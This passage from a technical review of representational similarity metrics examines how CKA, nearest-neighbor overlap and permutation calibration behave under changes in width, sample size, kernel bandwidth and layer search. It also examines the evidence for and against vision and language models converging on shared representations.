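When the categories are far apart, MMᵀ dominates the centered similarity table. When all inputs belong to one category, M is the same for every input, so centering removes it and leaves only WWᵀ.

CKA can rise with width even when the share of variance that two layers have in common stays fixed. Suppose ten categories account for 30% of the variance in each layer, spread evenly over nine directions, and the layers represent the categories the same way but have nothing else in common. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other directions, CKA with unlimited inputs is 0.71 at a width of 128, 0.95 at 1,024 and 0.99 at 4,096.

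In the challenge, entrants chose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would differ as much as possible. The winning entry used only images of dogs and their wild relatives, which brought the average CKA down to 0.446. Part of that drop came from optimization, since the winners searched 6,250 such images for the ones on which the models differed most.

The other half of the challenge was to choose the 20 models with the highest average CKA. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* won with 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the baseline, by choosing mostly small convolutional networks. Its entrants had expected vision transformers to agree most, but an all-transformer set scored 0.49 and 0.39 on their two practice measures, against 0.68 and 0.65 for the winning set. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which describes both winning entries, calls this "capacity-forced convergence", meaning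 that small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations and so rely on the categories that every classifier must learn.

The evidence that capacity is the cause is weak. A set of larger convolutional networks from the same entrants scored 0.736, almost as high, and the winning set included VGG-11, which has more than 100 million parameters. A competing entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, credits similar architecture instead, though its best set scored lower, at 0.729. Low capacity also does not imply a narrow layer. GhostNet, one of the small networks chosen, ends in 1,280 units, compared with 768 for ViT-B.

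Coarse structure also dominates outside image classification. Comparing vision models with language models, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) found much stronger alignment between the centers of clusters than between points within a cluster, and the first ten principal components captured most of the alignment. The same problem appeared in the study of four transformers and Mamba, which used ten categories of text. The models' average agreement about which categories are similar was 0.91, but fell to 0.81 without code and multilingual text, which every model placed far from the other categories. With shuffled category labels, the agreement averaged 0.63.

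The same problem affects representational similarity analysis, a related method from neuroscience. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems that classify objects can easily score high, and points out that networks that score high against the brain still fail to explain most psychological experiments on vision.

Subtracting each category's mean representation from the representations of its images before computing CKA removes agreement about categories without changing the images. Reporting CKA with and without this subtraction shows whether two widths differ in how well they agree about categories or about individual images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* cautions that similarity between models is not necessarily consistent from one dataset to another, so both values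 depend on the dataset as well as the models.

### Recording only some of the units

Using too few inputs raises biased CKA, while sampling too few units lowers it. Debiasing does not correct the effect of too few units, which matters most for brain recordings because they cover a small sample of the neurons in a region.

Chun and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator. CKA divides by the sum of squared covariances within each layer, which includes the covariance of every unit with itself. These terms make up a larger share of the sum in a small sample of units than in the full population, so the denominator is too large. The numerator compares units from two separate populations and has no such terms. If all units have equal variance, the expected debiased score is approximately

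true CKA / √((1 + (d₁ − 1)/q₁) × (1 + (d₂ − 1)/q₂))

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the full populations and q₁ and q₂ the numbers of units sampled. The number of inputs does not appear. For two populations with identical representations and a true CKA of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Effective dimension of both populations | 20 units from each | 200 units from each | 1,000 units from each |
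|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Kang and colleagues attribute the loss to the same mixing of principal components that lowers CCA on a subset of units. A component with high enough variance stays almost unchanged. A component whose variance is below a threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to units, spreads over so many others that its squared correlation with the original is only on the order of 1/n. This reduces the correlations mᵢⱼ in the CKA formula.

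The estimator that Chun and colleagues propose leaves out the products that pair a unit with itself or an input with itself. In simulations, it recovered a true CKA of 1 even from small samples of units. They also applied it to recordings from two monkeys looking at photographs, with about 1,000 electrodes in each animal across three visual areas. Two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of one animal should score close to 1. The usual estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the corrected one came close to 1.

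The corrected CKA between the two monkeys fell from about 0.6 in V1, the earliest visual area of the three, to 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, the latest. The match between convolutional networks and the monkeys fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT, so relative to the similarity between the monkeys, the networks did about equally well in all three areas. Their lower score in IT therefore doesn't by itself show that they are poor models of later vision. This comparison would have been unreliable with the usual estimators, because their bias was small for V1 but large for V4 and IT, even with every available electrode.

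In Murphy and colleagues' random-number test, debiased CKA stayed at zero for any number of columns. Chun and colleagues also point out that this does not show that the score is insensitive to the number of neurons. This bias multiplies the true value, which is zero in that test, so the test cannot reveal it.

With their power-law correction, Kang and colleagues came close to a true CKA of 1 from only about 20 simulated neurons. When they applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, another early visual area, the estimated similarity to every model rose, and some models with low raw scores overtook others. The true values for V2 are unknown, so the new ranking depends on the power-law assumption. A simulation with 30 neurons and 200 inputs shows that such reversals can happen, at least for CCA with ten components. One model matched the simulated brain on its first three components, and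 another matched it better on the next three. The second model was more similar overall but scored lower because sampling reduced the measured similarity more for its components.

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, so the score needs no correction when the network itself is the object of study. The bias returns if they sample units to give two layers the same width, and its size still depends on the layers' effective dimension. With 200 units sampled from each layer, the score is 96% of its true value if both layers have an effective dimension of 10, but 40% if both have one of 300.

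### The bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel

CKA can also use a nonlinear kernel, usually the Gaussian

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. A small bandwidth should emphasize close neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs so that the scale of the activations would not matter. They found that Gaussian and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments.

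In wide layers with concentrated distances, this similarity is a mathematical necessity. Let m be the median distance and σ = s × m. The squared distance between two different inputs is then m²(1 + ε), where ε is small, and

exp(−(1 + ε)/(2s²)) ≈ e^(−1/(2s²)) × (1 − ε/(2s²))

Centering removes the constant part and leaves a table proportional to −ε, and therefore to minus the squared distances. Multiplying a table of squared distances by −½ and centering its rows and columns gives exactly the centered table of dot products. Since CKA ignores scale, the Gaussian kernel contains the same information about pairs of different inputs as the linear one.

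In *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, El Karoui (2010) proved a general result of this kind for data whose dimension grows in proportion to the number of inputs. He cautions that real data may not fit his models, which put all data points near a sphere and almost perpendicular to each other.

A large bandwidth also brings Gaussian CKA close to linear CKA, at any dimension. *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* (Alvarez) proves that the difference between the two shrinks as 1/s², where s is the bandwidth. The bound on the difference depends on the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance. This ratio approaches 1 when distances concentrate and is higher when there are outliers. A later paper, *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026), explains geometrically that the distances between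 inputs under the kernel become proportional to the original distances as the bandwidth grows.

The approximation for concentrated distances does not hold on the diagonal of the kernel matrix. An input's distance to itself is zero, so ε is −1 and the kernel equals 1. At small bandwidths, this makes the diagonal far larger relative to the other entries than it is with a linear kernel, which raises the chance level of biased CKA. For two unrelated layers of 128 independent Gaussian units and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.11 with the linear kernel, 0.17 with a bandwidth equal to the median distance, 0.55 with half the median and nearly 1 with a fifth of it. The unbiased estimator leaves out the diagonal and brings all four to zero.

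Davari and colleagues drew points from two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. CKA fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with Gaussian kernels of larger bandwidth, but it did not change with a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. The small bandwidth probably explains this apparent robustness. It makes the similarity between two typical points about 0.000004, so the table of pairwise similarities is almost exactly 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and any two such tables match. Davari and colleagues warn that such a small bandwidth captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships. A Gaussian kernel does protect against a single distant input, because that input's similarity to every other input cannot fall below zero.

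Setting the bandwidth to the same fraction of the median distance can also make the kernel behave differently in two layers. With a bandwidth of half the median, the similarity between two inputs varies by only about 4% across pairs in a layer of 4,096 independent units with equal variance, so the kernel is practically linear. In the 4,096-unit layer with an effective dimension of 40, the similarity typically ranges from 0.64 to 1.55 times its usual value, and close pairs begin to count for more. A comparison between these layers would mix two notions of similarity, even with the unbiased estimator.

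## Nearest-neighbor overlap and the size of the neighborhood

Neighbor overlap counts only each input's closest neighbors, which a Gaussian kernel often fails to isolate in wide layers. The average score for two unrelated layers is the same at any width. The score still depends heavily on the number of neighbors and inputs, and this dependence underlies a dispute over whether large models come to represent the world in the same way.

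### Definition and chance level

For each input i, let N_A(i) be its k nearest neighbors in one representation and N_B(i) its k nearest in the other, leaving out i itself. Neighbor overlap is

average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the inputs on both lists. The order of the neighbors within a list does not matter, and neither do their distances. The score is therefore invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, and even to a nonlinear stretching of all distances, as long as their order stays the same. An arbitrary linear map can change it.

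If the layers are unrelated, each neighbor on the first list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second, because the second list contains k of the n − 1 other inputs. The two lists then share k × k/(n − 1) inputs on average, and dividing by k gives the chance level

k/(n − 1)

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the overlap expected by chance, k/(n − 1), is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. For comparison, biased CKA averages 0.80 for two unrelated layers of 4,096 independent units with equal variance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that the formula holds for any two representations when their inputs are paired at random, so it does not require Gaussian data. As Gröger and colleagues point out, researchers can also keep k the same across experiments, whereas the architecture determines the width.

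### Why a width-free chance level is not enough

Neighbor overlap has the same chance level and the same ceiling of 1 at every width, but it does not respond equally to equal amounts of shared signal. Take the earlier example of two layers that share 500 directions and otherwise contain independent noise. An input's squared distances to the others in one layer then have a correlation of about 0.51 with those in the other layer at a width of 1,024, and 0.88 at 4,096. Treating the distances as Gaussian gives these overlaps:

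| Neighbors (k) | Inputs (n) | Chance level | Overlap at width 1,024 | Overlap at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

With ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, the wider pair scores almost four times as high, although both pairs have the same number of shared directions and the same fraction of shared variance. As with debiased CKA, the wider layers spread their noise over more directions, so here the noise disturbs the order of the distances less.

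The score also depends on k and n, even when the layers stay the same. With k = n − 1, both lists contain all the other inputs, so the overlap is 1 for any two layers. In the example, the score depends on the ratio k/n, so ten neighbors out of a thousand give the same result as ten thousand out of a million. Subtracting the chance level barely corrects for this. It lowers the narrow pair's score of 0.13 by 0.01 with 1,024 inputs, and its score of 0.01 by almost nothing with a million.

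Hubs, the inputs that appear on many neighbor lists in high-dimensional data, can raise the score further. Suppose that in both models, five of the ten neighbors on every list are drawn at random from the same 50 of 1,024 inputs, and the other five are drawn at random from the rest. The overlap is then about 0.05, five times the chance level, even though the models agree only on which inputs are hubs. Shuffling the pairing doesn't reveal this effect, because it also breaks the match between the two models' hubs.

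Width might also increase overlap by making the representations more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) models a representation as a sum of a few feature directions, one for each attribute of the input. A wider layer has room for directions that are closer to perpendicular, so the features interfere less with each other. The paper extracted feature directions from 30 models and found that they were closer to perpendicular in the wider ones. If this explanation is right, wider models score higher partly because their representations really are more alike, and a perfect correction for width would have to preserve that part of the increase.

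### The evidence for convergence

Neighbor overlap is the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. They averaged each language model's activations over the caption's tokens, clipped unusually large activations, scaled every vector to unit length and computed the overlap with k = 10. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers.

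Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with the vision models, and the relationship was close to linear. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that larger models can represent more functions and so are more likely to find the same good solution.

The best language–vision score was 0.16, which is 16 times the chance level. On average, though, fewer than two of an input's ten neighbors were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models. Some of the mismatch must come from the captions, which omit much of what is in an image. In a separate test, longer and more detailed captions raised the score.

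They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but choosing a metric after another has shown little weakens the evidence somewhat. They also tried a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are neighbors in both models, and the trend became clearer as they lowered k.

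### Larger galleries

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it, so two models could agree on them because both recognize the same broad categories. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the same 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries and searching for their neighbors in larger sets, or galleries. One gallery contained a million pairs from Wikipedia, and another 15 million from a different web collection.

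Nearest neighbors became much closer as the gallery grew. For the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.80 in the small gallery to 0.91 in the gallery of a million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

At k = 10, overlap between the two models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the gallery grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the gallery size, the overlap stayed stable.

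At k = 10, the ratio of agreement to chance rose from about 14 to about 12,000. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is irrelevant because identical representations would have the same neighbors at every k and n, and a model pair with 1% overlap is far from that.

They also ruled out several simpler explanations. The scores still fell when they reselected the best layers for each gallery size, used other models, or replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words, although the longer descriptions raised all the scores. Two models of the same kind also kept most of their overlap. With k = 1 and up to a million inputs, the overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models.

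In the gallery of a million pairs, better language models no longer had a clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = n/100. Even in the original setup, recent language models that did better on reasoning benchmarks did not have the higher overlap that the old trend predicted.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share only coarse structure, meaning roughly which broad categories exist and how they relate, and arrange the details differently. As evidence, they report that on ImageNet with 500-word captions, the rank correlation between the two models' distances was 0.75 when they kept only each model's three largest principal components and 0.55 when they kept all of them.

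Another result from the same test fits the conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the distances between class averages, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, agreement between vision and language models falls short by about as much on broad categories as on differences within a category.

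### Neighbors that cross the boundary

Shi and colleagues argue that at least part of the fall comes from a change of scale. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the inputs, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. With k fixed, a larger gallery therefore compares the models over shorter distances, so the two scores measure different things.

Their argument relies on a theorem about which neighbors get replaced. The second model places some of an input's ten nearest neighbors from the first model farther away and brings other inputs closer. Each model's list has ten neighbors, so exactly one new neighbor replaces each one that drops out, and each replacement lowers that input's overlap by a tenth of its maximum.

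The number of replacements can be predicted using a cutoff distance in the second model, set so that the expected number of old neighbors beyond it equals the expected number of newcomers within it. Shi and colleagues prove that the expected number of replacements differs from this common value by at most the square root of half the value. The prediction can therefore be off by up to 2 when the value is 8 out of 10 neighbors, but by only up to 20 when it is 800 out of 1,000. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws but makes no assumption about why the models disagree.

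As the gallery grows and k stays fixed, the neighborhood's boundary moves inward and more inputs lie close to it. A small difference in how two representations measure distance is then enough to replace a neighbor, though it would not have mattered with a thousand inputs.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. The median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. Part of this fall is due to the drop in the chance level, which is 0.04 with 256 photographs. After rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the overlap still falls from about 0.054 to 0.008.

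Each doubling of the number of inputs, n, lowered the overlap by about 33% for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models and 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds, whereas chance overlap would fall by 50%. At the same k/n, the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other, while those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%.

These results agree with what Koepke and colleagues measured, so the dispute is about interpretation. In the table's example, the two layers share 500 directions exactly, down to the smallest differences, yet at a width of 1,024 their overlap falls from 0.13 to 0.01 as the gallery grows to a million. It stays at 0.13 if k grows in proportion. Both findings can therefore occur even when the shared part is not coarse, because unshared noise matters more as the candidates get closer together.

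The comparison with models of the same kind is also inconclusive. It shows that overlap can stay high in a large gallery, but a slower decline may just mean that two models agree more to begin with. In the table, both pairs share the same 500 directions, yet the pair with the higher overall agreement loses half its score while the other loses more than 90%.

The theorem has not been tested on whether it predicts scores on new data. Shi and colleagues planned such a test but dropped it because every method they tried for estimating the necessary quantities failed a preliminary check. They claim only that the change of scale explains part of the fall. Koepke and colleagues are still right that vision and language models are far from having the same representation.

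### Shared neighbors and shared distances

Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between their results could come from the scale of the comparison or from the use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates which inputs are related from how far apart they are, and examines both locally and globally.

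For a global score that ignores distances, they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links, called edges, that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of edges that two models' trees have in common. Its chance level also does not depend on width. A tree on n inputs contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, so an edge of one tree is in an unrelated tree with probability 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

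You et al. compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on both tree overlap and neighbor overlap. Larger models generally scored higher on both measures, which had a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models converge on global as well as local relationships.

They then required the distances to match as well, by giving a shared neighbor or edge less weight the more its relative length differed between the models. When a 10% mismatch reduced the weight to 0.39, neighbor overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap 35%. When a 1% mismatch reduced the weight that much, both kept less than 6%. Some loss is inevitable under a stricter rule, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which suggests that the models converge on which inputs are related much more than on how far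 apart they are.

To test whether one model simply stretches the other's distances, Shi and colleagues fitted curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so stretching is not the main reason that the distances differ.

The claim about global structure is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree must link every input to its nearest neighbor. If it did not, one could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing a longer one. Two inputs can share a link if each is the other's nearest neighbor, but each input can belong to only one such pair, so nearest-neighbor links make up at least half of the tree. In the models that Shi and colleagues examined, they made up about 85%.

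About 88% of the tree edges shared by a vision model and a language model were nearest-neighbor links. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbor overlap at k = 1, which would explain much of the correlation that You and colleagues found. The other edges connect separate groups of neighbors, so they are better evidence of global structure. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of these edges than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models share more. Models may share these longer links nearly as often as nearest-neighbor links, because nearest-neighbor links make up 85% of all tree edges, only slightly less than their 88% of shared edges.

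### What to hold fixed

A comparison of neighbor overlap between models should use the same inputs, the same k and the same gallery. If the galleries differ in size, keeping k/n the same is a reasonable substitute when k is at least 10, though the COCO results do not support it for k = 1. Reporting overlap at several values of k shows whether one pair of models has higher overlap at every neighborhood size tested or only at large ones.

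Nearest-neighbor overlap depends on which inputs are used as well as how many. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models have more neighbors in common for frequent words than for rare ones, so a list of common words would make any two models look more alike. Near-duplicates also raise the score, because almost any model places them next to each other.

Each image should also have the same number of captions in every comparison. Koepke and colleagues took a dataset with one image per caption and added more generated images, up to 12 per caption. Overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbors had become other images of the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbors were still different captions. This mismatch lowered the overlap, although neither model had changed.

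Preprocessing can reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap between vision models and the BLOOMZ family of language models at middle layers. With Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the rank correlation between language-model size and overlap was 0.84. When they scaled the vectors to unit length without first clipping large activations, the correlation was −0.92. Subtracting the mean before scaling also changes which inputs are neighbors, and Bangachev and colleagues found that this consistently raises agreement between models.

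Even with all of this held fixed, a higher overlap between wider layers shows only that the two layers have more nearest neighbors in common. It doesn't show that they have more directions in common, as the 500 shared directions in the table illustrate. A paper that tries to explain the difference should also report each layer's effective dimension and how often the most common neighbors appear, since noise spread over more directions and shared hubs can both raise the score.

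## Permutation baselines and the search over layers

Permutation calibration estimates a score's chance level by simulation, so it works for any score, unlike the score-specific formulas described so far. The method shuffles one model's inputs so that its rows no longer match the other model's, then measures the score again. Gröger and colleagues turned this old statistical idea into a general correction for similarity scores. They also extended it to correct for the inflation caused by reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers, which is a common practice.

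### Shuffle, threshold, rescale

Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs. Calibration takes four steps:

1. Compute the score s with the true pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X as it is, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the true one. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the significance level.
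4. Rescale the true score so that τ becomes 0 and the highest possible score, s_max, becomes 1:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With K = 200 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st of 201 scores, so ten scores lie above it. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.

Suppose two layers with an effective dimension of 1,024 have a CKA of 0.60, and two layers with an effective dimension of 128 have a CKA of 0.30, both on 1,024 inputs. The thresholds are about 0.50 and 0.11, so the calibrated scores are

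(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

(0.30 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.21

One raw score is twice the other, but the calibrated scores are almost equal.

Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the two representations. Each keeps its width, covariance and outliers, so the threshold reflects these properties, including the effects of preprocessing, without anyone having to model them.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the two representations are unrelated, the true pairing is statistically indistinguishable from a shuffled one. The true score is then equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks, so the probability that it is among the top ten is 10/201, or just under 5%. Unrelated layers therefore get a calibrated score above zero at most 5% of the time, whichever similarity score is used and however the activations are distributed.

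The same shuffles give a p-value, which is the number of scores at least as high as the true one (counting the true one) divided by K + 1. It shows how strong the evidence is that the layers are related at all, but it is a poor measure of how similar they are.

For CKA and neighbor overlap, each shuffle only rearranges tables that are already computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for neighbor overlap. CCA and its variants need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle. Calibration also fails for CCA in very wide layers, because the real and shuffled pairings both score 1 and the calibration formula becomes 0/0.

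### Agreement with debiased CKA

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, using Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of columns to rows. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and its false positive rate was at most 5%. In another test, they added noise to two matrices with a shared signal. Raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6 when the noise had drowned out the signal, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

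With 1,024 inputs, calibrated CKA was also very close to debiased CKA. Shuffled scores vary so little at this sample size (standard deviation at most about 0.0014) that the threshold is almost exactly the chance level c. Calibration therefore amounts to computing (score − c)/(1 − c), which is the right correction for two layers with the same effective dimension.

Calibration does not recover the true CKA when the two layers have different effective dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 128 and 8,192, the chance level is 0.31. A true CKA of 0.10 gives a raw score of about 0.345, which calibration reduces to 0.046, less than half the true value. The synthetic matrices in each pair had the same number of columns, so the test could not reveal this problem. Vision and language models can differ a lot in effective dimension, so debiased CKA is the better choice when comparing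 them. Calibration, however, also works for scores that have no debiased version.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. For a model with 24 layers and another with 12, they are choosing from 288 scores. If the scores are noisy, the highest will be above average even when the models' representations are unrelated.

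Let M be the number of layer pairs, μ the average score of unrelated layers and σ a measure of how much their scores vary by chance. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant that can be set to 3. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Going from 100 to 10,000 layer pairs raises it only from 2.1 to 3.0. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, the expected maximum would rise from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

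The bound also holds for correlated scores, but their actual maximum is lower. Each transformer block only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighboring layers are similar, and a shuffle that happens to raise the score of one layer pair tends to raise the scores of nearby pairs. The 288 scores therefore give far fewer than 288 independent chances at a high value. If all the layers within each model were identical, all 288 scores would be equal, and searching over them would not raise the maximum.

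Taking the maximum over layer pairs can still produce a false positive when each pair is calibrated separately. At a 5% significance level, about 14 of 288 unrelated pairs would score above zero on average, and the maximum would be one of those scores.

The solution is to calibrate the maximum itself. One applies the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes the scores of all layer pairs and records the highest. Repeating this K times gives K shuffled maxima, which set the threshold for the observed maximum. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between them. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the scores would vary more independently, and the threshold would be too high. This is a version of a procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993 for testing many hypotheses at once. The comparison of neighbor overlap and spanning trees by You and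 colleagues also uses it.

Gröger and colleagues tested the effect of searching over layers on simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and so did the highest score when they calibrated each layer pair separately. When they calibrated the maximum itself, it stayed level.

In this simulation, all layers were independent and had the same width. Independence exaggerates the effect of the number of layers, and equal widths hide the fact that some layers of a real model have a much higher chance level than others.

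The second effect is far larger. With 1,024 inputs, even 3.9 standard deviations of CKA is only about 0.005. Shi and colleagues measured how much the search contributed in 136 pairs of real vision and language models. The average shuffled maximum was only 0.00006 higher than the average shuffled score of the single layer pair with the highest chance level. So two unrelated models get a high maximum mainly because the search finds the layers with the highest effective dimension, and the number of layers it searches hardly matters.

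### 204 vision–language pairs

Using the calibrated maximum lowers the correlation between CKA and a language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models and measured the same correlation for other scores.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
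| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They found a similar contrast when they replaced the images with videos. CKA showed no trend, while neighbor overlap rose with the language model's capability for the two largest video models.

Vision and language models resemble each other under CKA. All 204 pairs had p-values below 0.05, and most were at 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. However, the increase in similarity with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

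The contrast between the two kinds of score is weaker evidence than it appears. When k = 10, neighbor overlap has a chance level of about 0.01 for every pair of models, so calibration removes almost nothing and the trend was certain to remain. Width can still explain part of that trend. In the earlier example of two layers that share 500 directions, calibration only lowers the overlap from 0.13 to 0.12 at a width of 1,024 and from 0.50 to 0.49 at 4,096.

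Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel was nearly 1 before calibration and about zero after. But a very narrow kernel gives almost any two layers a raw score near 1, so the calibrated score probably reflects the kernel's insensitivity. The length-weighted overlaps of You and colleagues are better evidence for the same claim.

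### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the maximum can itself make a trend disappear. The chance level of CKA for a layer pair grows with the effective dimensions of the two layers, and the threshold for the maximum is just above the highest chance level of any layer pair. If that highest chance level rises faster with model size than the best score does, the calibrated score falls while the raw score rises.

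The condition is easier to see if one rewrites the calibrated score, with s_max = 1, as

1 − (1 − s) / (1 − τ)

The calibrated score falls whenever 1 − τ shrinks by a larger factor than 1 − s. For example, if the best score rises from 0.30 to 0.32 between a small model and a large one, and the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the calibrated score falls from 0.18 to 0.15. This problem mostly doesn't affect neighbor overlap and debiased CKA, because their chance levels are the same for every layer pair.

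To see how often this happens, Shi and colleagues compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models on the same 1,024 captioned images. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the language model's size and the score, then averaged these correlations over the vision models. An average of 1 means the score rises with every step up in size for every vision model.

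| Family | Sizes | Maximum CKA, raw | Maximum CKA, calibrated | Maximum debiased CKA | CKA at mid depth, calibrated | CKA at last layer, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The BLOOMZ models fit the objection best. From the smallest model to the largest, the average best score rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the average threshold from 0.135 to 0.184. Rescaling these averages gives 0.23 and 0.25, which removes most of the increase. However, the score and the threshold came from different parts of the network. In four of the five sizes, the highest chance level was in the first two layers of the language model, where the effective dimension rose from 134 in the smallest model to more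 than 240 in the three largest. The best matches were mostly in the last tenth of the network.

The layer pairs that produced the best BLOOMZ scores had thresholds between 0.107 and 0.121 at every size. Subtracting those thresholds instead gives a trend of 0.76. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether any two layers are related, because an unrelated pair of early layers could have produced a high score. But when used to measure how similar the best-matching layers are, it subtracts the chance level of the wrong layers.

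LLaMA-1 had the largest reversal, from 0.68 to −0.85. Between the 7B and 30B models, the best score rose by 0.014 and the threshold by 0.033. Shi and colleagues had used the effective dimensions of each model's layers to predict a drop before computing any scores for the two larger models.

However, the raw increase in LLaMA-1 seems to have come from the chance level, in which case removing it by calibration was correct. The highest chance level and the best match are both in the late layers. Subtracting the threshold of the best-matching layer pair gives a trend of −0.91. Calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum gives −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would stay positive. Debiased CKA, which needs no calibration, also has a negative trend.

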